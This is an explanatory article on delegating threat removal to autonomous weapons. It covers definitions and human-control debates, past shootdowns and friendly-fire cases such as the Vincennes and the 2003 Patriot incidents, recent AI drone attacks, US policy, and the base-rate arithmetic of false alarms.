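# Delegating the Removal of Threats to Autonomous Weapons: Control, Escalation and Deterrence

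## What does it mean to delegate threat removal to a machine?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. These weapons need not look like robots, and some use no artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts for radar transmitters and dives on them, could already select and attack targets on its own in the early 1990s. Newer weapons carry software trained to recognise types of target from images, so they can search for a wider range of targets.

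Threat removal means destroying or disabling an object, person or force that appears to be attacking or about to attack. Delegating it means letting a machine judge that something is a threat and act on that judgement. Armed forces have reason to want this because a machine reacts faster than a crew and keeps working after jamming has cut the radio link to its operator. The US government also argued in a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The main worry, which follows from the design itself, is that whoever switches the weapon on may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

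### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a single use of force against one target or group of targets. When a warship defends itself against a missile, its radar first detects an echo. The computer links that echo to later ones to form a track, which gives the object's speed and course. It then compares the track with stored profiles and classifies the object as a threat or as something harmless, such as an airliner. The remaining steps are the decision to fire, the attack, and an assessment of whether the object is still coming. Military staffs use a slightly longer list for targets that turn up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, discusses this list in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

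How people and the machine divide the work depends on whether a human is in, on or out of the decision "loop". A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop can watch each engagement and stop it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. The table shows a typical division of the work, though real systems combine features from different columns.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
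|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Follow | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Classify as a threat | Machine proposes, person confirms | Machine, with a person watching | Machine |
| Decide | Person approves each engagement | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Attack | Machine, after approval | Machine, while a person can still halt it | Machine |
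| Assess | Person, using the machine's sensors | Machine and person | Machine during the mission, people afterwards |

The right-hand column is a little misleading because people do a good deal before activation, as Sari shows with the Harpy. Its designers and operators decided in advance that active enemy radars are military objectives, assembled a library of their signals, and set how closely a signal must match. After launch, the drone circles over an area, compares the signals it detects with the library, and dives at any radar that matches. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

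People cannot establish in advance that a particular object is one of the kind they had in mind, a step Sari calls individuation. A commander can decide that mobile rocket launchers are fair targets without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. An autonomous weapon therefore picks the individual target from a kind that people have chosen.

### Three tasks that the word "threat" runs together

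How hard it is to pick the instance depends on what "threat" means, and the word covers at least three different jobs.

One form of threat removal is intercepting a missile in flight, where the threat is a physical event already under way. A computer can work out where the missile will land from its position and speed, and nobody needs to know what the people who fired it were thinking.

A machine that searches an area for a class of military object has a different task, which is to recognize members of that class. The radar that a Harpy drone finds may not be attacking anyone at that moment. It counts as a threat because it belongs to a class that people put on a list. Recognition can be easy, as when a radar gives off a signal. It is harder for the Israeli SPICE-250, which Sari discusses alongside the Harpy. This weapon compares its camera image with learned images of target types, so it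 has to use visible features as a proxy for the facts that make something a lawful target.

Delegating threat removal can also mean striking people or forces because a machine predicts that they will attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) describes a system that comes close to this, a database called Lavender that the Israeli military has used in choosing targets. Lavender draws on phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address to give each person a risk score, then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so the details deserve some caution.

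This kind of prediction is much harder for a machine than interception or recognition. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives part of the reason: software may excel at predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and still fail at inferring intentions from actions. Tanks massing near a border look much the same whether their government plans an invasion, an exercise or a bluff, and the government may not have decided yet. Its decision may also depend on what the other side does next, including whether the other side's machines go on alert.

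Mistaken predictions of an attack are also hard to detect. When an interceptor misses, its designers know within seconds, but a strike on a predicted attacker destroys the only thing that could have shown whether the prediction was right. Human commanders face the same problem with the same evidence, and if they wait for certainty they may lose the war's first battle. But a commander's misjudgement affects one decision, whereas software repeats its error wherever the same pattern appears.

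The timing of force also matters. Reactive force answers an attack already under way, as when a ship shoots down an incoming missile. A pre-emptive strike hits an enemy believed to be about to attack, such as loaded bombers on a runway with their engines running. A preventive strike hits an enemy who is not about to attack but might become dangerous later, for instance by bombing a factory that could produce missiles in five years. Interception is reactive. Area search mostly happens in a war that has already begun, so the question of who strikes first has already been settled. Acting on predictions is pre-emptive at best, and becomes preventive as the forecast extends from minutes to months. Risk scores make this shift easy because they can rate how dangerous someone is without estimating when the danger will arise.

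### Weapons and advice

Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Such software proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to people, and militaries have used simpler versions since the 1970s. Israel says that a human operator must always approve lethal action. Sari distinguishes autonomous weapons from tools that inform human decisions by their capacity to select a target without a human.

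In practice, the line blurs when approval takes seconds. Suppose software nominates 1,200 targets in a ten-hour shift and one officer reviews them all, with 30 seconds for each. The officer has time to see that an entry has a name, a score and a location, but not to reopen the phone records behind the score, and so has almost no basis for using the legal power to refuse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes refusal even less likely. SIPRI adds that even users who fully understand a system's logic may be unable to assess its output thoroughly, because time is short or the data are complex.

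A quick decision can still be a good one if the officer has enough time to check the evidence behind the machine's proposal. An officer who takes five seconds to approve the interception of a missile may be deciding well, because the relevant evidence is a path on a screen and five seconds is enough to read it.

Wood and colleagues go further and suggest that machine advice can be a greater moral hazard than an autonomous weapon. A system that nominates people for attack lets its users hand over the weighty part of the decision while appearing to keep it, whereas the problems with many autonomous weapons are mainly about reliability. That comparison seems fair for a missile that looks for tanks within a small area. It is harder to accept for an autonomous weapon that attacked people based on a score, because its users would have handed over the same decision and also the last chance to refuse.

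The weapon itself can also be hard to classify. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final call on each attack. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, cites the Altius to show that autonomy depends partly on how people choose to operate a machine. Some Ukrainian drones have a "last mile" module that takes over targeting when jamming cuts the link to the operator, so the same drone can change category mid-flight.

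### The dispute over definitions

Other writers most often start from the American definition. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Such a weapon is operator-supervised if an operator can monitor and halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The directive requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and fielding, and it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Campaigners and many scholars prefer "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much people must understand, decide and be able to stop, but neither phrase has an agreed test.

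The American scheme is hard to apply when a person selects a "specific target group." In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are attacking what a person selected or selecting targets themselves. The drones' hardware is the same either way, so the answer depends on how much the earlier human selection still covers.

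In 2026 the argument moved from drones to the software behind them. A presidential memorandum of June 5 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande proposed that the update should cover the programs that link sensors to weapons. They reason from the directive's wording, which classifies a system by what it does, whatever its physical form. Software that merges sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns a drone to each one would therefore be selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense if no operator stood in between. A rule that covered only the drone would miss the software that makes the choice. Bondar and Mande nonetheless want the United States to build such software sooner.

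Their logic is hard to fault for software that can launch an attack by itself. But they also want the directive to reach any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover Lavender and much ordinary intelligence software, so the directive would no longer single out programs that act alone. Just Security prefers a narrower change that would set clearer limits on target groups and state where software that plans and carries out several steps fits. It also accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon.

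The question has some urgency because American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions (human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (human on the loop). NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, also includes the Pentagon's reply that its current AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

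There is no binding international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The closest is a draft by a group of government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The experts had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Sari wants it removed again, partly because listing separate functions encourages states to give a person a token role in one of them and declare the weapon exempt. The word "lethal" also caused difficulty, and the draft specified that a weapon used only to damage objects or injure people still counts.

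In September 2026, 128 states agreed by consensus on a text that The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes as non-binding. Before the text was adopted, the chair said for the record that the group understood its "working characterization" to depend on what a system can do, whatever the designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that reading, the Altius could count as an autonomous weapon even while an operator approves every shot. Under Just Security's approach, which gives weight to how a military chooses to operate the system, it would be semi-autonomous. In November, the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal status open.

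### Deterrence, stability and escalation

A rival who knows that such a weapon exists will react to it, and may be deterred from attacking. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making it look too harmful to the attacker or too likely to fail. For example, a government leaves its neighbour's port alone because it expects to lose its own port within the hour. Automated deterrence relies on a response that needs little or no further human decision, such as a missile battery set to fire back at any launcher that fires on it.

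Strategic stability is a situation in which no side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. SIPRI uses the term specifically for nuclear-armed states. For example, two rivals are in this situation if their missile submarines would survive any surprise attack, because each could still retaliate. The ability to retaliate after a first attack is called a second-strike capability.

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity or extent, and SIPRI distinguishes three kinds by the escalating side's intent. Deliberate escalation occurs when a state means to raise the stakes, as when a government losing a conventional war uses a nuclear weapon to force an end to it. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act whose effect the actor did not foresee. For example, one side disables a satellite to hamper enemy artillery, but the enemy also relies on that satellite for warning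 of nuclear attack and readies its missiles. Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, as when a border drone misidentifies a rescue helicopter as an attacker and shoots it down, and the other side opens fire in response.

Autonomous weapons fit these categories awkwardly because their owner deliberately switched them on but did not choose the particular strike. The escalation was inadvertent if the weapon hit the kind of target its owner intended and the rival's reaction surprised the owner, and accidental if the weapon misidentified the helicopter. The rival sees only the wreckage and may well conclude that someone ordered the strike.

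## Where do machines already do this, and what has gone wrong?

Navies have let machines decide when to fire for more than forty years. In 1980 the US Navy began to equip its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, because an anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres in about seven seconds. In automatic mode, Phalanx carries out every step of an engagement itself, using limits on speed and course that the crew has set, and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. A sailor can stop it but has little time to notice a mistake.

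Phalanx has a narrow job. Other weapons leave different decisions to the machine.

| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence guns on ships, and similar devices on tanks | Which speeds and courses count as an attack, and when to switch to automatic | Whether an object is within those limits, and when to fire |
| Missile defence in an automatic mode | The rules for classifying tracks, and which classes it may engage | What each track is, and whether to launch |
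| Radar-hunting drones | A search area and a library of radar signals | Which radar to dive on |
| Drones with last-mile guidance | The individual target | Where that target is once the link has failed |
| Experimental drones that search by camera | An area or a site, and types of object | Which object to attack |

### Weapons in service

Tank crews have even less time to react than sailors. Israel's Trophy system uses small radars on the turret to detect a rocket-propelled grenade and fires a burst of metal pellets into its path. A grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second, too quickly for anyone to approve the interception.

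Automatic guns have also hit their own side. During an exercise in 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, kept firing at the falling wreckage, and hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. In the 1991 Gulf War, the gun on USS Jarrett locked on to chaff, metal strips the battleship Missouri had launched to confuse an Iraqi missile, and several rounds struck the Missouri. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft because its gun aimed at the plane instead of the target the plane was towing. Both crew members ejected, and investigators found that an officer had ordered fire too early. Phalanx identifies threats by how they move, and wreckage, chaff or a friendly aircraft can all move in ways that fit its criteria.

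Missiles with a range of tens of kilometres can reach airliners and friendly aircraft. Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for larger warships, lets a crew write rules in advance, for example to engage anything that flies fast and low towards the ship and gives no friendly reply. Depending on the mode, the computer alerts the crew, recommends a launch, or launches unless somebody stops it. Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile, has a similar automatic mode designed for heavy missile attacks. Both rely on identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An aircraft that doesn't answer is not necessarily hostile, because its transponder may be broken.

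The Harop, a later weapon from the maker of the radar-hunting Harpy, can home in on a radar by itself or let an operator pick the target through a camera. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian air defences in 2020. In May 2025 India reported strikes on air-defence radars in Pakistan, and Pakistan reported shooting down 25 Harops. We can't tell from either statement, or from wreckage, whether operators chose the targets.

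Drones with last-mile guidance are far more common. The operator flies by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then keeps that patch of the image centred, so the drone can finish its dive even if jamming cuts the link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian outlet's digest of a New York Times investigation, reports that by August 2026 machine vision had come into use at scale only for this final stage. A person still chooses the target, but the software can lose the marked vehicle behind smoke and settle on the one beside it.

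### Libya and Ukraine: evidence and claims

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from a UN panel of experts on Libya. In March 2021 the panel wrote that forces of the government in Tripoli had hunted the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, with armed drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, but it did not describe any specific attack in which a Kargu had chosen its own target. *«طائرات روبوتية مسيّرة قاتلة»... سجلت أولى الضحايا*, an Asharq Al-Awsat article taken from New Scientist, points out that the panel also gave no source for the claim and did not establish whether anyone had died. The manufacturer, STM, maintained that an operator has to select the target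 and order the attack. The report is decent evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode was in Libya, but weak evidence that anyone used that mode.

The same article is mainly about a Ukrainian test. Alexander Kokhanovsky, a drone manufacturer, told New Scientist in 2026 that a military unit had launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. They flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The quadcopters transmitted no video. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and the unit inferred that the quadcopters had hit them.

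*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) presented the test as the first autonomous killing of humans. That may be right, but something else on the front line could have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovsky did not oversee the test himself, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions.

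Investigators have better evidence of autonomy in a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a small drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a student and two men. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the New York Times why they believe no operator guided it, and Meduza lists their reasons. The drone was flying with about five others, and none of them was transmitting. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for an operator's signals. Inside them, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The memory was not encrypted, so the investigators could examine stored pictures of the terrain and code that indicated which kinds of object the software was trained to attack. They think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick its own aiming point there, probably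 a propane tank.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone could not get round a building near the station and exploded short of its target. CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

All of these findings come from one side in a war. The Times's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia recognised its product, but the article did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three. The missing antennas make remote control implausible, but it is less certain how much the software chose. Autonomy also explains little about the deaths, since people had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and a pilot with a working video link would have flown it to the same place.

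Jamming is pushing both armies toward more autonomous drones. Ukrainian intelligence had already described another Russian drone, the V2U, which carries the same Nvidia computer. It navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs, probably because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

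Ukraine's position is unclear. Sources in its defence companies told New Scientist that the government bars AI from the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovsky said that officials were discussing looser rules. Taken literally, the ban would outlaw last-mile guidance, so it presumably concerns drones that choose their own targets. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing such drones in Russian-annexed Crimea. As of late August 2026, Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

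### Where American policy is heading

The United States has not announced any use of AI that selects and attacks people on its own. But its April 2026 targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at, foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor. A new chapter on the future says the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine is unclassified but unpublished, and what outsiders know of it comes from a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

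The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines to address them, but does not supply any. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use.

The Pentagon has denied that its AI selects or strikes targets autonomously, and has said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements are about the present, so they don't contradict the chapter, which is about the future. The denial is also limited to AI, so it need not cover Phalanx, which has selected and fired at targets in automatic mode for decades but follows fixed rules that few people would call AI.

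One argument for more automation is that it could improve accuracy. The revision, which also has new material on reducing civilian harm, came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could help prevent errors, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. People would still make the decision. Anthropic, an AI company whose tools the Pentagon has used in its Iran operations, accepts that kind of help but fell out with the department over fully autonomous weapons. It argues that the technology is not reliable enough and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

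The Pentagon also plans to put its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the internal timetable that Owen West and Max Strasiser, the officials in charge, issued on 30 November. They intend to put forward a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

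Whether they succeed depends partly on Congress. Vincent reports that a new command of this kind needs a statute. But according to the National Law Review, the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the Senate must confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in the annual defence bill, but support looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

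The command's name suggests more delegation than its mission does. West and Strasiser say it will rapidly build and sustain cheap unmanned forces, but they do not mention who selects targets. People could fly or drive many of these machines by remote control. But an army that buys drones faster than it trains pilots will want machines to do more of the pilots' work. The US Army's guidance for the project already calls for "autonomous fires", which means artillery or missiles, by fiscal year 2028.

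In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how an updated weapons directive would prevent friendly fire. He warned that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing allied soldiers or civilians, and that host countries would then close their bases to American forces. The doctrine seems to take the general problem into account, since it includes an appendix on the history of automation in targeting. Any such history has to cover the airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988.

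### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes.

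The USS Vincennes's sensors tracked Iran Air Flight 655 correctly. The ship's tapes show the plane climbing steadily through a civilian air corridor at an ordinary speed and transmitting a civilian code. The computer did not classify it as a fighter. An operator took it for an Iranian F-14 after his console showed a military code as well. Fogarty's team concluded that he had probably left the device that reads these codes set to the range of Bandar Abbas, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After someone announced an F-14, the crew continued to treat the plane as one. Crew members reported that it was descending and gathering speed as it approached, although the ship's own data showed it climbing.

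The ship broadcast warnings, most of them on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning that the plane might be a threat and deciding to engage it. He authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board about seven minutes after take-off.

Fogarty attributed the misreadings largely to stress and to an unconscious distortion of data: people who expected an attack heard each report as part of one. The large screens that the captain watched added to the problem because they did not display altitude. Later analysts suggested that a reused track number also contributed. The network linking the ships' computers had given the plane a new number and assigned its old one to an American aircraft that was descending far away, so a sailor who typed in the old number would have read a falling altitude.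 The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was also tracking the airliner, judged it harmless.

Advocates of automation can fairly cite this case, because people overrode correct data. But an automatic mode might still have shot down the plane, depending on the rules the crew had written. During a gun battle, a sensible officer might write a rule to fire on any aircraft that approaches the ship from an Iranian military airfield and ignores warnings.

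### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado bomber for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait, and the battery's radar showed it coming down towards the battery. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were far too broad. The battery queried the plane's IFF (identification friend or foe) system but got no answer, perhaps because the transponder had lost power. The crew also had little contact with the headquarters that had the wider picture, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

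The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen aboard the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams. The board observed that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the software, which encourages automation bias. It also judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the plane's path was changing.

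Two days later, instruments in an American F-16 indicated that a radar had locked on to it. The pilot fired a missile and wrecked the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the officer in charge doubted the track and ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. Because the battery was in automatic mode, this let the computer fire, and it did so at once. If Scharre is right, no human decided to shoot at that moment, although several people on duty could have prevented the launch.

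In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over an area with some 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly plane. With that many chances, even a very rare fault is likely to occur. The task force found that IFF had worked poorly and that the batteries lacked a shared picture of the sky. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a barrage of missiles better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

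### The Soviet missile warning, 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It soon reported four more. Soviet satellites detected launches by the glow of rocket exhaust, and that night sunlight reflecting off high clouds reached a satellite's sensors at an unusual angle. The software classed the reflections as launches and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

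A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and the Soviet leadership needed most of that time to make decisions. Within minutes, Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellites, and that ground radars had not confirmed the attack. The radars could not have seen a missile until it rose above their horizon, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence at first. No missiles came, but Petrov admitted that he had not been sure the alarm was false.

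The Soviet inquiry never produced a public report like Fogarty's, so most of the details come from interviews with Petrov and the recollections of his commander, Yuri Votintsev. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although popular accounts say he declined to start a nuclear war. He decided what to tell his superiors when they had the least information, and they might have dismissed the alarm themselves once the radars detected no missiles.

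Petrov and the crew of the cruiser Vincennes reasoned in much the same way, which complicates the argument for human control that people often draw from contrasting Petrov's judgement with the machine's error. Each interpreted the sensor data in the light of what they expected the enemy to do, which helped Petrov but misled the crew. Petrov expected an American attack to be enormous, so five missiles looked wrong to him. The sailors were already under fire, and a climbing airliner looked to them like part of the battle. Petrov also had an advantage unrelated to temperament, because he could wait for a separate set of sensors, whereas Rogers believed he might lose his ship if he waited.

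### Friendly fire in recent operations

Several shootdowns in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran superficially resemble those in Patriot's record. On 1 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences in a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Kuwait shoots down US jets*, and early suspicion fell on surface-to-air missiles. Sources familiar with initial reports then told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). In *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, Valduga (2026) reported in September that Congressional Research Service data list all three aircraft as losses to friendly fire.

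There is no published finding that automation played a part in the Kuwaiti case, and if the anonymous accounts are right, the mistake was human. A former pilot quoted by Hindustan Times said that a pilot on air defence should query the other plane's transponder, then identify the plane by eye, and fire only if it shows hostile intent. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait.

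An American F-16 crashed off Oman on 4 December, and its pilot survived. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people familiar with the first review believe another American fighter shot it down. Central Command was still investigating the cause at the time. These early accounts contain no evidence on whether automation played a part.

On 21 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg, an Aegis ship of the same class as the Vincennes, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which found the incident entirely avoidable and traced it to miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. Equipment that fails to show a crew where its own aircraft are has a technical fault, but a different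 one from a computer that fires by itself.

### The attacks that automatic defences have stopped

Keeping a defence switched off can be deadly too. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's automatic Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died. The crew of the Vincennes knew this history well when they patrolled the same region fourteen months later. In 2006 a Hezbollah missile killed four sailors on the Israeli corvette Hanit, whose crew had not activated its automatic defences because nobody expected such a weapon off Lebanon.

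Automated defences have also had successes. In January 2024, American officials reported that the Phalanx on the destroyer Gravely had shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship, after it got past the longer-range defences. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight confirmed kills and one probable. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. The Israeli military claims to stop about nine in ten of the rest.

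Such figures need care because they usually come from the force that did the shooting. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriot had stopped most of the Iraqi Scud missiles it engaged. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. It also found that a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia never fired at the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers because of a tiny rounding error in its computer's clock. After the computer had run for about 100 hours, the error had grown to a third of a second, so the radar was searching more than half a kilometre from the missile.

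In 2003, Patriot batteries fired in eleven known engagements. Nine were against missiles, and two were against allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In 1991, a single Scud had killed more than nine times as many people. On this rough comparison, a commander who expected ballistic missiles would have good reason to keep the automatic mode on.

It is less clear that making the nine interceptions meant accepting the three deaths. The battery that hit the Tornado could have held its fire a little longer while keeping automatic fire against ballistic missiles, though waiting would have put the battery at some risk if the missile had been real. That rule would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, but it would not have saved Lieutenant White, because the software mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile.

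## How often would a machine strike something that was no threat?

Most of a machine's alarms can be false even if it is nearly always right, because real threats are rare. Suppose an air-defence system tracks 100,000 objects in a month, of which 100 are threats and the rest are airliners, friendly aircraft, birds and so on. Its classifier flags 99 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. That produces 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of the alarms are real.

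When the alarm sounds, the chance that the track is a threat is about 9 per cent. This chance depends on the base rate, the share of threats among all tracks. Before the alarm, the odds that a given track is a threat are 1 to 999. A threat is 99 times as likely as a harmless object to set off the alarm, so the alarm raises the odds to 99 to 999. Many people would guess 99 per cent, but that is the chance of an alarm given a threat, and an officer looking at an alarm needs the chance of a threat given an alarm.

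In a missile barrage where half of all tracks were missiles, 99 per cent of the same software's alarms would be real. In a month when nobody attacked, every alarm would be false. An error rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm in another.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it is equally accurate, it confirms 98 of the 99 real threats and only 10 of the 999 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms that pass both checks are real. But if the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both rely on the same radar, only about 16 per cent are real. Even if it repeats just a tenth, the figure is about 47 per cent. An infrared camera may therefore be a more useful second check than another program that reads the same radar echo, and an officer who sees only the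 machine's own summary adds little.

### When does an uncertain alarm justify a strike?

Whether 9 per cent is enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a track is a threat, C_false the cost of striking something harmless, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real threat alone. On average, striking costs (1 − p) × C_false and holding fire costs p × C_miss. Striking is the cheaper choice when

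p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If hitting a harmless object is as bad as missing a threat, a strike is justified only when the probability of a threat is above 50 per cent. If a miss is 20 times worse, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5 per cent, and an alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being right justifies a strike. A defender who acted on every such alarm would hit 999 harmless objects to stop 99 threats.

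That may be a sensible policy if the harmless objects are mostly birds and stray balloons. If they are airliners, it is hard to see how a miss could be 20 times worse than a false strike. If the target is another country's missile force, a false strike might start a war. Suppose that this risk makes a false strike 20 times worse than a miss. The threshold is then about 95 per cent, and even an alarm that has passed two independent checks does not reach it.

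The rule so far allows only striking or leaving the track alone, but a defender often has time to look again. The table uses the 1,098 alarms from the example and counts a false strike as 1 and a missed threat as 20. It assumes that the second look is independent of the first and equally good. The numbers are rounded.

| What the defender does | Harmless objects struck | Threats that get through | Total cost |
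|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes at every alarm | 999 | 0 | 999 |
| Ignores every alarm | 0 | 99 | 1,980 |
| Looks again, and no threat gets through meanwhile | 10 | 1 | 30 |
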